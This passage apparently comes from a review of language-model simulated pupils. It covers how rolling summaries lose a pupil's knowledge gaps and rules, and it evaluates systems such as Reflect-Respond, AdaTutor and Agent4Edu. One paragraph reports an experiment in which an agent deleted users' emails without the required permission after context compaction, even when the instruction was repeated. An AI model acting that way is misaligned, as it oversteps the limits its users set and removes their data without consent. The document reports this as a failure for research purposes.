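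The question rule fails even earlier. At first, the pupil has to ask whenever the teacher's message leaves out a reason. After one rewrite, the pupil has to ask when something is unclear. The rule is still in the summary, but it will hardly ever apply, because very little about binary search is unclear to the underlying model. By step 3 the model has dropped the rule, perhaps to make room for the midpoint.

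*KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for long-running agents, states the general problem formally. If C is the operation that shortens a history, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same short version, C(H₁) = C(H₂). Suppose the teacher explained the range update in H₁ and only mentioned it in H₂. The summary "Is learning how to update the range" could describe either history. A pupil with only that summary cannot tell which lesson it had, however capable the model is.

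Rewriting can also distort what the teacher did explain, giving the pupil a misconception that the teacher never taught. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that models tend to drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. The rule "when the middle item is too small, move the lower end to just past it" could become "move the lower end to just past the middle item." A pupil using the shortened rule to search for 8 in the list 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 44, 57 would look at 20, keep the half above it and report that 8 is missing.

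### How long a line lasts

If a line survives each rewrite independently with probability *p*, it survives *n* rewrites with probability *pⁿ*. The chance that it survives 50 rewrites is about 0.36 when *p* is 0.98 and about 0.61 when *p* is 0.99. For a pupil that needs both the line stating its gap and the line stating its question rule, the chance that both last 50 rewrites is about 0.13 when *p* is 0.98 and 0.37 when *p* is 0.99, if the two lines survive independently.

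The rates of 0.98 and 0.99 are illustrative assumptions, and measured losses are mostly larger. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) scattered 20 project decisions, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3, through an 88-turn conversation, mentioning each once. They then had a model summarise the conversation and, after more work, summarise the summary. On average, 91% of the decisions survived the first round, 62% the second and 46% the third. That is about 0.77 per rewrite, and at that rate practically none would survive 50 rewrites.

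Those summaries had to shrink the text to about a thirty-first of its length by the third round. A short profile should last longer in a summary that stays the same size. But the kind of failure matters as much as the rate. When a decision disappeared from the summary, the model confidently carried on with the usual default. A model simulating a pupil would, by default, know how binary search works.

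Coding agents produce longer chains of summaries. When an agent's context window is nearly full, its software typically replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called context compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules out of three, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

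Those averages imply that, after the first summary, roughly 93 to 95% of the remaining rules survive each rewrite. This estimate is shaky because the agents that compacted most often also left out the most rules per summary. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, so the later averages give more weight to the worse model. The gap between them suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

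The length of the text also affects what a summary keeps. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in long histories and found that, on average, only 17% survived a single compaction. Most of those histories were about 100,000 tokens long, and the chat histories combined well over a hundred separate conversations, so a summariser could easily treat an early instruction as no longer relevant. With 10,000 tokens of agent history, which is much closer to a tutoring session, the best retention was around 90%.

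The formula also treats each loss as a separate event, but a bad rewrite can remove many lines at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes. In one case from *AnalogAgent* (2026), a study of circuit design, the retained text shrank more gradually, from 4,100 tokens to 1,400 over 30 iterations. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries become less stable as the context grows. A pupil might therefore keep its profile through 40 rewrites and lose all of it in the next.

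### Gaps and rules are the easiest lines to lose

Salle and colleagues also looked at real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the constraints that described a feature to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The team suggests that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the restrictions.

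A simulated pupil depends almost entirely on the two kinds that fared worst. "Ask why when a reason is missing" is an instruction about how to work, and "Does not know which end to move" identifies knowledge the pupil must not use. The model could carry on the lesson without either line, and would probably sound more helpful. This is an inference from coding agents, but the same reasoning applies.

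The wording of a line can help its uncertainty survive a rewrite. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 uncertain claims in two ways, with the doubt either in a bracketed aside or in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then compressed them, along with other notes, under very tight word limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of the labelled versions and 14.4% of the asides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the aside longer did not help. By analogy, "RANGE UPDATE: not known" should be more likely to survive than "(still a bit unsure about the range)", although Kwon tested doubts about facts, not gaps in a character's knowledge.

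*Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how memory systems turn hearsay into confident facts, recommends rewording the claim itself so that it is tentative, and warns against just attaching a label. Kwon measured whether the doubt was still in the notes, while *Manufactured Confidence* also considers whether an agent acts on it. A labelled line that reads "GAP: I can't tell which end of the range to move" would follow both this advice and Kwon's, even though the two seem opposed. It might still have no effect, since one model in *Manufactured Confidence*, qwen-72b, ignored expressions of doubt however they were worded.

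### Inserting the profile unchanged

All these losses happen to text that a model rewrites, which in RecurrentGPT's formula includes a profile stored in h, the short-term memory. A developer can instead put the profile in P, the prompt template, which the program copies into every step without asking the model to summarise it. The line about the range would then be identical at step 50 and step 1.

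In the coding experiments, the software gave the agent its system prompt again after each compaction, along with the new summary. The anti-cheating rules were in the first user message, so they lasted only if the summary repeated them. If they had been in the system prompt, the agent would have received them again after every compaction.

In the 2026 experiments on side constraints, Wang and colleagues tested something close to a fixed profile. A small model read each user message and copied any standing instruction into a separate list, which the program added to the end of the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the kind of conversation, while the summaries kept only 1% to 12%. When a model then had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without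 it, where guessing would give 50%. A developer who writes the profile in advance doesn't need the small model, and so can avoid losing the 5% to 10% of instructions it missed.

Keeping the text does not guarantee that the model obeys it. In another of their experiments, an agent was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13. It ran on gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model by current standards. Supplying the same text repeatedly is also a proposed remedy for drift, which can occur even when no text is missing.

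The question rule can stay in the template for the whole lesson, because the pupil should always ask about missing reasons. A fixed profile, like a read-only memory block, doesn't change during the lesson, so the program again needs a separate record of what the pupil has learned.

The record can also be a list of separate notes instead of a rolling summary. The system in *Agentic Context Engineering* stores its notes as numbered items. A model proposes additions, and an ordinary program merges them into the list. The model never rewrites the whole text, so it can't erase the profile in one careless rewrite. For the pupil, a lesson on midpoints would add an item about midpoints and leave the line about the range unchanged. As the list grows, the program has to remove duplicates from time to time.

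If the developer also keeps a rolling summary to remember jokes and examples from earlier in the lesson, it can contradict the profile, just as two memory blocks can contradict each other. The summary is more recent and more detailed, so a model that reads in it about a pupil "learning range updates" could reasonably conclude that the lesson had worked. It is probably safest to tell the summariser to leave out what the pupil knows, and to tell the pupil to rely only on the profile and the record of lessons for that.

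## Answering only from a stored knowledge state

A language model playing a pupil can ignore the profile it has been given, as GPT-4 apparently did in the formative study. Jin and colleagues responded with a pipeline called Reflect-Respond, which splits the pupil's turn into separate steps. The step that writes the reply receives only the recent conversation and a few entries from the pupil's knowledge state. The knowledge state is a stored record of what the pupil is supposed to know at that moment, and it is updated during the lesson.

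### From the teacher's message to the pupil's reply

The knowledge state contains two lists, one of facts and one of pieces of code. After a message from the teacher, GPT-4 runs four times, each time with a different prompt:

| Step | What GPT-4 receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | The last three messages | A sentence or piece of code, or "NONE" |
| Update | The record and the newly extracted knowledge | A new version of the record, as short as possible |
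| Retrieve | The conversation and the record | The positions of a few relevant entries |
| Compose | The conversation and the retrieved entries | The pupil's reply |

If Retrieve finds nothing relevant, the pupil gives a fixed reply: "I'm not sure how to do that. Could you explain it to me?"

In their later user study, Jin and colleagues used a pupil much like the one in the running example. Its list of facts was empty, and its list of code held the outline of a binary search with the whole range update missing. Suppose a teacher tells this pupil, "If the middle item is too small, move the lower end to just past it." Extract turns the message into a sentence, and Update adds it to the facts. When the teacher asks for the loop, Retrieve should select the outline and the new sentence, and Compose should write a loop that moves the lower end correctly but leaves the upper end unfinished.

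The prompts include worked examples of how a pupil with limited knowledge behaves. In one, the record holds only the opening line of a loop, so the pupil writes that line and adds a comment that it isn't sure what comes next. In another, the record contains the false claim that the list-sorting algorithm merge sort takes time proportional to n⁴, and the pupil repeats it. Jin and colleagues wrote 19 such examples for the pipeline, totaling 290 lines of ordinary language. Writing these takes far less work than writing the Java code for a SimStudent agent, and a teacher who wants a different pupil only has to write a different record.

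### A wrong lesson followed by a correct one

Jin and colleagues printed the record after each message of a lesson in which the teacher was wrong three times and then right three times. The record began with one fact, that binary search repeatedly divides the list in half.

| What the teacher says | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| Binary search uses a hashing function, which computes where a value is stored | Gains the false claim |
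| Code that moves the lower end up when the middle item is too large, and the upper end down when it is too small | Gains the reversed code |
| The worst-case time is O(N²), so it grows with the square of the list's length | Gains the false claim |
| Binary search is efficient on ordered data where any position can be reached in constant time | Gains the correct fact |
| Code that updates the range correctly | Gains the correct code, and two of the facts merge into one sentence |
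| The time is O(log N), because each step halves the range | O(log N) replaces O(N²), and the hashing claim apparently disappears |

The pipeline accepted all three false statements, as a trusting beginner should. It later removed the claim about hashing, although the last message was about running time and nobody had told the pupil that the hashing claim was wrong. The log doesn't show whether it removed the claim because looking a value up directly doesn't fit with halving a list, which an attentive pupil might notice, or because GPT-4 already knew that binary search does not use hashing.

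By contrast, the reversed code, which is the wrong-end misconception from the running example, was still in the record at the end of the lesson, next to the correct code that contradicts it. The pupil could then use either version in its next answer. When Jin and colleagues tested the pupil after this lesson, it answered all three questions about binary search code correctly.

They suggest two reasons why the pipeline tends to keep true statements and drop false ones. The Update prompt includes an instruction to keep the record short, which encourages GPT-4 to discard one of two conflicting statements. Language models also probably favour widespread knowledge, which is often correct.

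Update has the same weakness as a rolling summary, because GPT-4 rewrites the whole record each time. In the log, a message about code led it to reword the fact about halving, though the change was harmless. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found no education benchmark that scores whether a system can detect and undo a mistaken update to a learner's record.

### What the pupil could answer from each record

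To test the pipeline, Jin and colleagues wrote nine multiple-choice questions for each of binary search, merge sort and breadth-first search, which explores a network outward from a starting point. For each algorithm, three questions tested understanding, three asked the pupil to fill gaps in code, and three asked for analysis, such as how the running time grows. They ran every test five times, with GPT-4 set to vary its output as little as possible, and took the median score for each question.

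They first compared four starting records with the two updating steps switched off, so the pupil could not learn from the questions. These are the scores added up over the three algorithms:

| Starting record | Understanding (of 9) | Code (of 9) | Analysis (of 9) | Total (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts only | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Facts and wrong code | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
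| Facts and correct code | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the record can effectively set the pupil's level. The score of zero with an empty record is weak evidence for this, because a pupil with nothing to retrieve gives the fixed reply, which can't be correct. The score confirms that the pipeline stops the pupil from answering when it should, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 can hold back once it is allowed to answer.

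The facts-only pupil's score of zero on the nine code questions is more impressive, because it had something relevant to retrieve and GPT-4 could surely have filled in at least some of the gaps. An example in the Compose prompt suggests a reason. The retrieved text for a pupil with facts but no code ends with "I'm not sure how to implement it in code." If the program adds such a line whenever the code list is empty, each list separately limits what the pupil can answer.

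Wrong code is the harder test because the pupil has to answer, and answer incorrectly. Jin and colleagues write that their pupil, AlgoBo, followed the wrong code exactly and gave wrong answers. The merge sort scores fit that description, since AlgoBo got none of the three code questions right. But when given reversed code for binary search, it got all three right, the same score as with the correct code, which contradicts their description.

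The pupil's three correct answers must have come from GPT-4 itself or from lucky guesses, because the pupil's record supports none of them. One question asks for the lines that update the range, and one of its four options is the reversed code in the record, with different variable names. A pupil that followed its record would have chosen that option. Another asks where the right-hand end should go when the middle item is too large, which the reversed code also gets wrong. The third asks what a recursive version (one that calls itself on a smaller range) should check first, which the record doesn't cover.

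Adding the wrong code also raised the understanding score from 3 to 8, although the facts in the record stayed the same. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since even reversed code shows that the search compares the middle item with the target. But the pupil also correctly answered a binary search question about which item counts as the middle in a list with an even number of items, and neither the fact nor the code contains the answer.

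The record therefore controlled whether the pupil could say anything about code much better than it controlled whether the code was right. That is enough to simulate a pupil who has not learned the range update, but not to reliably simulate one with the wrong-end misconception.

### What the pupil learned from good and bad teaching

The second set of tests began with the facts-only record and turned the updating steps on. Jin and colleagues gave the pupil an irrelevant conversation, an incorrect lesson or a correct lesson, and then asked the same questions again. The totals, again added up over the three algorithms, are:

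| When the pupil took the test | Understanding (of 9) | Code (of 9) | Analysis (of 9) | Total (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| After irrelevant talk | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| After incorrect teaching | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| After correct teaching | 8 | 9 | 9 | 26 |

The pupil's starting score was 8 here and 5 in the previous table, although the record was the same. Scores can therefore differ by three points without any change in what the pupil has learned, so the one-point difference between wrong and correct code in the first set of tests is too small to show an effect. Both starting scores are also close to 6.75, the average that random guessing would produce with four options per question. Jin and colleagues asked the pupil to explain its choices so that they could check for guessing.

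The jump from 8 to 26 is too large to be noise, so the pupil does respond to correct teaching. But 26 out of 27 is suspiciously high. The correct lesson on binary search had only three messages, which covered the kind of data it suits, the code for updating the range, and running time. The pupil then answered all nine questions correctly, including ones the messages didn't cover, about what happens when the target is missing, which item is the middle of a list with an even number of items, and what the recursive version checks first. Under the standard Jin and colleagues set for the test, a well-configured pupil should do well only on questions that its record can answer.

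The incorrect lesson is the false-teaching check described earlier, and the pupil often answered correctly despite it. After seeing the reversed code, the pupil answered two of the three questions about binary search code correctly, up from none. Jin and colleagues explain that partly correct information can help. In their example, the pupil inferred from the reversed code that binary search returns a "not found" value when the target is missing. This is true, but the teacher's code contains no such instruction.

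The pupil also received both lessons in sequence. With the incorrect lesson first, its total went from 8 to 12 and then to 23. With the correct lesson first, the total rose from 8 to 25 and stayed there after the incorrect lesson. This pupil can learn the right method but hardly ever unlearns it. That may suit a teacher who makes a slip, since the lesson can continue, but it doesn't suit a system meant to help people discover their own mistakes. A person who teaches the range update correctly and then contradicts it would see no effect in the pupil's answers.

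The persistence test used only six irrelevant messages, split between two conversations. The first conversation included the fact that 7 times 7 is 49, a French sentence with its translation, and a list of foods sorted into fruit and vegetables. The second covered a square root, a Spanish saying and some mammals. The total went from 8 to 7 and then to 9. Jin and colleagues reasonably read this as stability, but six messages are too few to represent a whole lesson. Conversations in their user study averaged 17 messages in one group and 43 in the other.

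Even those six messages changed what the pupil retrieved. Jin and colleagues examined the changes in individual scores and found that the pupil was now retrieving relevant entries it had missed the first time. They suspect that an entry about binary search stands out more when the rest of the record is about French and fruit. They did not test a real lesson, which would fill the record with entries about binary search and might make the right one harder to pick out.

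All of these results come from the mid-2023 version of GPT-4, working in Korean. A current model would probably follow the four prompts more closely, but it would also be better at working out an answer from a fragment, so the scores after an incorrect lesson could fall or rise.

### Where GPT-4 can add what the record lacks

The same model runs all four steps with all its knowledge from training, and only its input changes. How much of that knowledge it can add depends on what each step allows it to write.

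Extract can record a more complete lesson than the teacher gave. In one of its worked examples, a pupil's loop starts counting from 1, and the teacher says it should start from 0. The extracted knowledge includes the corrected loop, which the teacher never wrote. The same example leaves another bug in the loop uncorrected because the teacher hadn't mentioned it. GPT-4 has to distinguish between what the teacher did and didn't address each time. For the binary search pupil, "you need to change the ends" could become a full and correct rule. Extract also reads the pupil's messages, so something the pupil accidentally revealed in one reply could be recorded as a lesson in the next.

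Update can favour the true side of a contradiction, as it did with O(N²). Retrieve is the most restricted step because it outputs only the positions of entries. It can't add new knowledge to the reply, though it can select the correct version of the code over the reversed one.

Compose is the least constrained step. It instructs GPT-4 to paraphrase the retrieved entries to fit the conversation, which in the tests included a question with four options. The entries don't name an option, so GPT-4 has to infer one from them, and it uses all of its knowledge to do so. This is probably how a record with reversed code produced the correct answer. The tests can't show whether this happened, because Jin and colleagues report scores only for the whole pipeline.

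This also helps explain why small changes in a record's wording mattered so much. They affect whether Retrieve selects an entry and what Compose infers from it, and the record's author controls neither. The pipeline was also slow, taking about 30 seconds to reply, and many participants in the user study complained about the delay.

### Recording whether the pupil knows something

Several later systems store less of what the teacher said and instead mark each skill as known or unknown. In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) used simulated students of this kind to train an automatic tutor. Each student has a list of small skills, such as interpreting the phrase "twice as many", and each skill is labeled mastered, unmastered or misconception. A misconception label includes the false belief itself, such as "twice means two more."

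After each message from the tutor, one call to the model decides whether any label should change. A second call then attempts the problem with the labels fixed, so the model can't solve the problem first and adjust the record to match. The approach draws on *PEARL* (2026), whose simulated students also have an explicit record of mastery and include a consistency check when writing the reply. Reflect-Respond has no such check, though one that compared the pupil's answer with the reversed code might have caught the mismatch.

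The labels suppressed much of the model's knowledge. The students ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which can normally solve most grade-school word problems. With gaps or misconceptions in their records, they solved 4.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard collection of such problems, at the first attempt. A tutor that only asked them to explain their reasoning raised the total to 7.3% after five turns, while one that used worked examples raised it to 66.4%. Five rounds of questioning brought out almost none of the suppressed knowledge, which is better evidence that the effect persists than a three-message exchange about fruit and French.

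It held less well on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, where the students' scores rose from 14.4% to 40.6% when the tutor only asked for explanations. Each session ended as soon as the student gave the right answer, so a student could find it by trying one option after another.

Ambati and colleagues also tested whether the record alone could preserve what a student had learned. They removed the teaching conversation and gave the students 300 new problems that needed the same skills. With the model unchanged, replacing the old labels with those from after relevant teaching raised accuracy from 5.0% to 67.7%.

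However, a label carries much less information than a lesson. Once the record lists "twice as many" as mastered, the model can use everything it knows about doubling, whether the tutor explained it well, badly or only in part. The 67.7% therefore shows that the record can switch a skill on, but not that the students were using the tutor's explanation. Similarly, a binary search pupil labelled "range update: mastered" could write a perfect loop after a teacher had explained only the lower end. Reflect-Respond at least tries to treat the two ends separately.

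AdaTutor improves the handling of misconceptions in a way that any designer could copy. Before using a false belief, Ambati and colleagues tested it on problems that involved the relevant skill, and they kept it only if the student followed the belief and scored lower than a student who had mastered the skill. The reversed binary search code would have failed that test, because the pupil who had it scored as well on code as the pupil with the correct version.

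TeachTune, the direct successor to Reflect-Respond, also starts from a list of skills. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025), a review of the field, describes it as using three prompts. One turns the teacher's settings for knowledge and personality into a profile, one updates the knowledge state after each turn, and one writes the reply from the state, the profile and the conversation so far. The most dependable part of Reflect-Respond's control was a fixed reply triggered when retrieval returned nothing. The review's description of TeachTune includes no retrieval step, so it has no point at which an empty result would trigger such a reply.

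### Learners that forget

A pupil whose record only grows never forgets anything. Jin and colleagues suggest that Update could drop the entries the pupil has used least recently, to imitate a limited memory, but they didn't build this. The next three systems all keep a record for much longer than one lesson, and two of them include a forgetting rule. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent4Edu*, simulated individual pupils working through exercises. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents*, ran a system called LearnerAgent through a simulated school year. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Imperfect Learner*, built SimLearner, which simulates a child learning science at primary school.

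| System | What the record holds | How it forgets | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Edu | Past exercises, a rewritten summary and estimates of proficiency | Drops old exercises from long-term memory | Whether it predicts real pupils' results |
| LearnerAgent | Notes, exam answers, reflections, debates and scores | No forgetting rule | Whether different types of learner behave differently |
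| SimLearner | Past lessons, a mastery score for each concept and study habits | Lowers mastery scores over time | Whether its knowledge fits its school grade |

Agent4Edu copies each exercise and its result into a permanent log that the agent can't read directly. The five latest exercises are also in short-term memory, which the agent can read. Each exercise has a counter that starts at 1 and goes up by 1 whenever the pupil practises something similar. When the counter passes 5, the exercise enters long-term memory. The forgetting rule for long-term memory is

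g = 1 / (1 + e^−(n−i))

where *i* is the step at which the pupil did the exercise and *n* is the current step. The program forgets the exercise when g is greater than 0.99, and resets its counter.

The threshold turns the formula's smooth curve into a cut-off. The value of g is 0.982 after four steps and 0.993 after five, so every exercise at least five steps old qualifies for forgetting. The counter can rise by only 1 per step, so with these settings an exercise needs at least five more steps to enter long-term memory, and by then it already qualifies for forgetting. Under the published formula, only the summary and the proficiency estimates last. But Gao and colleagues report that predictions got worse when they removed either the counter or the forgetting rule, so the actual program may work differently from the description.

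SimLearner's rule is more gradual. Each concept has a mastery score μ between 0 and 1, which changes after a learning episode:

μₜ₊₁ = 0.95 μₜ + 0.25 w

Here *w* is how well the pupil handled the concept in that episode. A pupil who starts at 0 and handles it perfectly each time would reach 0.25, 0.49, 0.71 and 0.93 in four episodes. A fifth would take the score above 1, so the program presumably caps it. If the score then decays by 5% in each episode without practice, it halves in about 14 episodes.

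If the binary search pupil's score for the range update falls from 0.8 to 0.4, GPT-4 can still write the loop, but it has to choose what a pupil at 0.4 would get wrong. The score doesn't specify whether that pupil would move the wrong end, forget to skip the midpoint, or leave the line blank. Deleting the range update rule from a Reflect-Respond record would be cruder but easier to check, because with no related entries left, the pupil should go back to its fixed reply.

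Tutoring systems use simulated forgetting differently. *Always-On Agents* describes TASA, a tutor that lowers its estimate of what a real student still remembers and uses that estimate to decide when to revise a topic.

### How the long-term records were checked

Agent4Edu is the only one of these three systems tested against real pupils' results. Gao and colleagues used 18,045 answers to maths and physics exercises from 500 Chinese high-school students. They gave the agent the first 90% of each student's answers and had it predict whether the student got the rest right. With GPT-3.5, it was correct 66.70% of the time, compared with 65.72% for the best older prediction method.

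Despite that one-point lead, the agent seems to have almost never identified the exercises that a student would fail. Gao and colleagues also report an F1 score of 79.84%, which combines how many of the predicted successes were real with how many of the real successes the agent predicted. If they calculated F1 in the usual way, with right answers as the positive class, the F1 and accuracy figures imply that the agent correctly predicted a right answer in about 65.9% of cases and a wrong answer in about 0.8%. A program that always predicted success would then have had an accuracy of at least 65.9%, already above the best older method.

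A simulated beginner's wrong answers matter most. The test scored the agent's prediction of success or failure, which doesn't show whether the agent would make the mistake itself. Agent4Edu writes a solution and then predicts whether it is correct, so it could write a perfect solution and still predict failure.

LearnerAgent simulates a year of studying English grammar for China's college entrance exam. Its learners take weekly tests, study new material for three weeks of each month, and take a 50-question exam in the fourth week. Their short-term memory holds only the last three turns. Everything else goes into a long-term store, from which the program retrieves what each task needs, such as earlier summaries for a weekly lesson or notes from the whole year for the final exam. This is a sensible way to keep a year of study available to a model with a small context window.

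The experiment did not test whether knowledge can be withheld from a learner. Three of the four learners have a personality (deep, surface or lazy) and the fourth has none, but no profile lists grammar that the learner should not know. All four run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and nothing stops that model from using grammar it learned in training. Scores rose over the year, and all the learners except the lazy one did better on the final exam than on the same 100 questions at the start. Those gains could come from useful notes in the prompt, but they can't show that a learner was ignorant of a rule until the teacher explained it.

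Yuan and colleagues did show that the personalities lead to different behaviour. The deep learner did best on "trap" questions, which look like earlier exercises but have a different answer. But some of the differences depended on the model. The surface learner was best at reviewing the current month's material with Qwen, while the deep learner was best with Llama 3.1 8B. No human learners took part, so we can't tell from the experiment which pattern is more realistic.

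SimLearner's test comes closer to measuring withheld knowledge. Liu and colleagues set it up as a first-grader and asked it questions from grades 1 to 5. A convincing first-grader should do badly on the later grades. Across the grades, its knowledge matched the US science standards much more closely than that of the same kind of agent without the memory system. However, a curriculum describes what children should know, and some real children know more while others know less. Testing against a curriculum is still an improvement on many earlier studies. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite a review of studies of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019, almost half of which had no formal validation.

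LearnerAgent also has a result on adaptability. After each monthly exam, learners who had chosen different answers to a question debated it. Learners with the right answer kept it in 87% to 98% of debates against a wrong opponent, while learners with a wrong answer accepted a correct one in only 17% to 22%. They mostly kept their answers, right or wrong, which is nearly the opposite of the Reflect-Respond pupil, which easily gave up its errors. The learners were debating fellow pupils, and might have changed their answers more often for a teacher.

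## Deciding when the agent asks and what it asks

A stored record can limit what a simulated pupil answers, but it doesn't make the pupil ask useful questions. The GPT-4 pupil in the formative study asked for help 91 times and accepted vague explanations. Teachers rarely make up for the pupil's poor questioning on their own. Shahriar, Ameen and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond prior knowledge* that students in the teacher's role often dictate what they already know or what to do, without reflecting on it.

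A designer has to control four separate things about a pupil's questions:

| What to control | Example with the binary search pupil | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often it asks | One question every few messages | It pesters the teacher or falls silent |
| When it asks | Just after the teacher skips a reason | It interrupts a teacher who is writing code |
| What kind of question it asks | "Why must the list be sorted?" | It only ever asks "Can you help me?" |
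| What the question reveals | "Which end moves?" | It asks "Why does `low` move to `mid + 1` and not to `mid`?" |

The question about `mid + 1` would be very useful in a lesson. But a pupil who doesn't know how to update the range couldn't ask it, because the question already includes the update.

### A questioner mode on a timer

Jin and colleagues added a component called Mode-shifting to their pupil. Most of the time the pupil is in a help-receiver mode, in which it learns from the teacher and asks for explanations. Every third message, the program switches it to a questioner mode, which works as follows:

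1. GPT-4 writes a thinking question. While the teacher is explaining the idea or helping with code, this is a "why" question about what the teacher has said. In the open discussion afterwards, GPT-4 brings up another algorithm or a real-life example and asks how it relates to the lesson.
2. A classifier, trained on rated answers from the formative study, judges the teacher's reply.
3. If the reply falls short, the program chooses a preset follow-up, such as "Can you elaborate?", and a language model rewords it to suit the conversation.
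4. The follow-ups continue until the teacher answers in depth with a valid example. The pupil then summarises the answer and goes back to receiving help.

In one lesson, the pupil asked whether the midpoint is always the best place to look. The teacher replied that other methods take longer but didn't say why. When the pupil asked how they take longer, the teacher explained that a search from the beginning might have to check every item, whereas binary search doesn't.

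An ordinary counter triggers the questioner mode, so the schedule can't be lost the way a rule in a rolling summary can. But the counter doesn't track whether the teacher left anything out. Suppose a teacher sends 30 messages, and 6 of them leave out a reason. A pupil that questions every third message regardless of content will, on average, question 2 of those 6 and 8 of the 24 that left nothing out. Mode-shifting may do a little better, because GPT-4 receives the conversation and could ask about an earlier gap. Jin and colleagues chose the interval after pilot tests, to balance prompting the teacher against distracting them.

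### The follow-up rules behind the loop

The follow-ups come from a protocol called constructive tutee inquiry (a tutee is a pupil being tutored). Shahriar and Matsuda (*Can You Clarify What You Said?*, 2021) designed it for SimStudent, the older agent that learns to solve equations.

SimStudent asks its opening questions in response to events. If the teacher demonstrates a step, it asks why they did that. If the teacher rejects a step it suggested, it asks why the step is wrong. The protocol then checks the teacher's answer against these conditions in order:

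| The teacher's answer | What the pupil does next |
|---|---|
| Is vague | Asks for more explanation |
| Contradicts what the pupil has learned | Points to the rule it learned and asks why it is wrong |
| Agrees with what the pupil has learned | Asks for an example |
| Shows that the teacher is stuck | Asks how to turn the problem into a familiar one |
| Does none of these | Summarises the answer and moves on |

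None of these questions requires expert knowledge of the subject. Shahriar and Matsuda contrast this with an earlier set of question prompts for Betty's Brain, which required a complete expert model. The binary search pupil can ask "Can you elaborate?" without knowing which end moves. To spot a contradiction, it only has to compare the teacher's answer with its own knowledge state. If the teacher first moves the lower end when the middle item is too small and later moves the upper end in the same case, the pupil can point out the difference without knowing which version is right.

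The first trial involved 30 middle-school students who taught equation solving. A researcher typed the agent's questions by hand, asking 16 students the opening questions and follow-ups from the protocol and the other 14 only the opening questions. Knowledge-building answers made up 12% of responses in the follow-up group and 4% in the other. The two groups had similar average test scores afterwards, but among students who started with below-average conceptual knowledge, those who got follow-ups learned more of it. That result comes from a small part of an already small sample.

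The trial also suggests that asking more questions is not enough. The number of questions a student answered didn't predict how much conceptual knowledge they gained, but the number of knowledge-building answers did predict their later conceptual score. The weaker students received an average of 49 follow-ups each, which produced only about five knowledge-building answers. Shahriar and Matsuda put the yield at 24%, which seems inconsistent with those averages. Some earlier studies they cite found that constantly asking for explanations harms the teacher's learning.

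Two years later, Shahriar and Matsuda (2023), in *What and How You Explain Matters*, automated the protocol with a classifier trained on 2,676 answers from 165 students to sort replies into seven types. An answer counts as knowledge-building if it explains why a step is right or wrong and uses a term such as "coefficient". The agent asks at most three follow-ups. If the answer is still inadequate, the agent tells the teacher that it is confused and will come back to the point later. The program stores the operation, and the agent repeats its opening question the next time that operation comes up. This kind of persistent memory is useful for a pupil because it preserves an unanswered question instead of a fact.

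In a randomised trial with 33 students, those who received follow-up questions scored 75% on the final test and the others scored 66%. The difference was significant after adjustment for earlier scores, but modest, at 0.35 standard deviations. The students who received follow-ups also gave about 19 knowledge-building answers each, compared with 4 for the others. Over the first 30 opening questions, they increasingly gave such answers before the agent had asked any follow-up.

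These results are harder to interpret because the classifier relies on key terms. If the agent keeps asking until a student says "coefficient", it may be teaching students to use the word. Shahriar and Matsuda raise the similar possibility that students learned to solve equations with the terms without understanding them deeply, since the gain on conceptual questions alone was not significant. The key terms also bring some subject knowledge back into the design, because a version for binary search would need its own list of terms and its own rated answers.

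### Forty novices teach a pupil that asks why

Jin and colleagues tested Mode-shifting with 40 people who had not mastered binary search. Each taught a pupil that ran on Reflect-Respond and started from the same knowledge state. For half of them, the pupil also used Mode-shifting, and the system included an adviser called Teaching Helper. When a participant only gave orders or explained without checking the pupil's understanding, Teaching Helper blocked the send button until the participant picked a better approach.

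| Measure | Plain pupil | Mode-shifting and Teaching Helper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-building messages during problem-solving | 3.5% | 8.4% | 0.03 |
| Messages per conversation | 17 | 43 | Below 0.01 |
| "AlgoBo was a student struggling with binary search" (1 to 7) | 3.15 | 4.60 | 0.01 |
| "The conversation helped me discover new knowledge" (1 to 7) | 3.25 | 4.95 | Below 0.01 |
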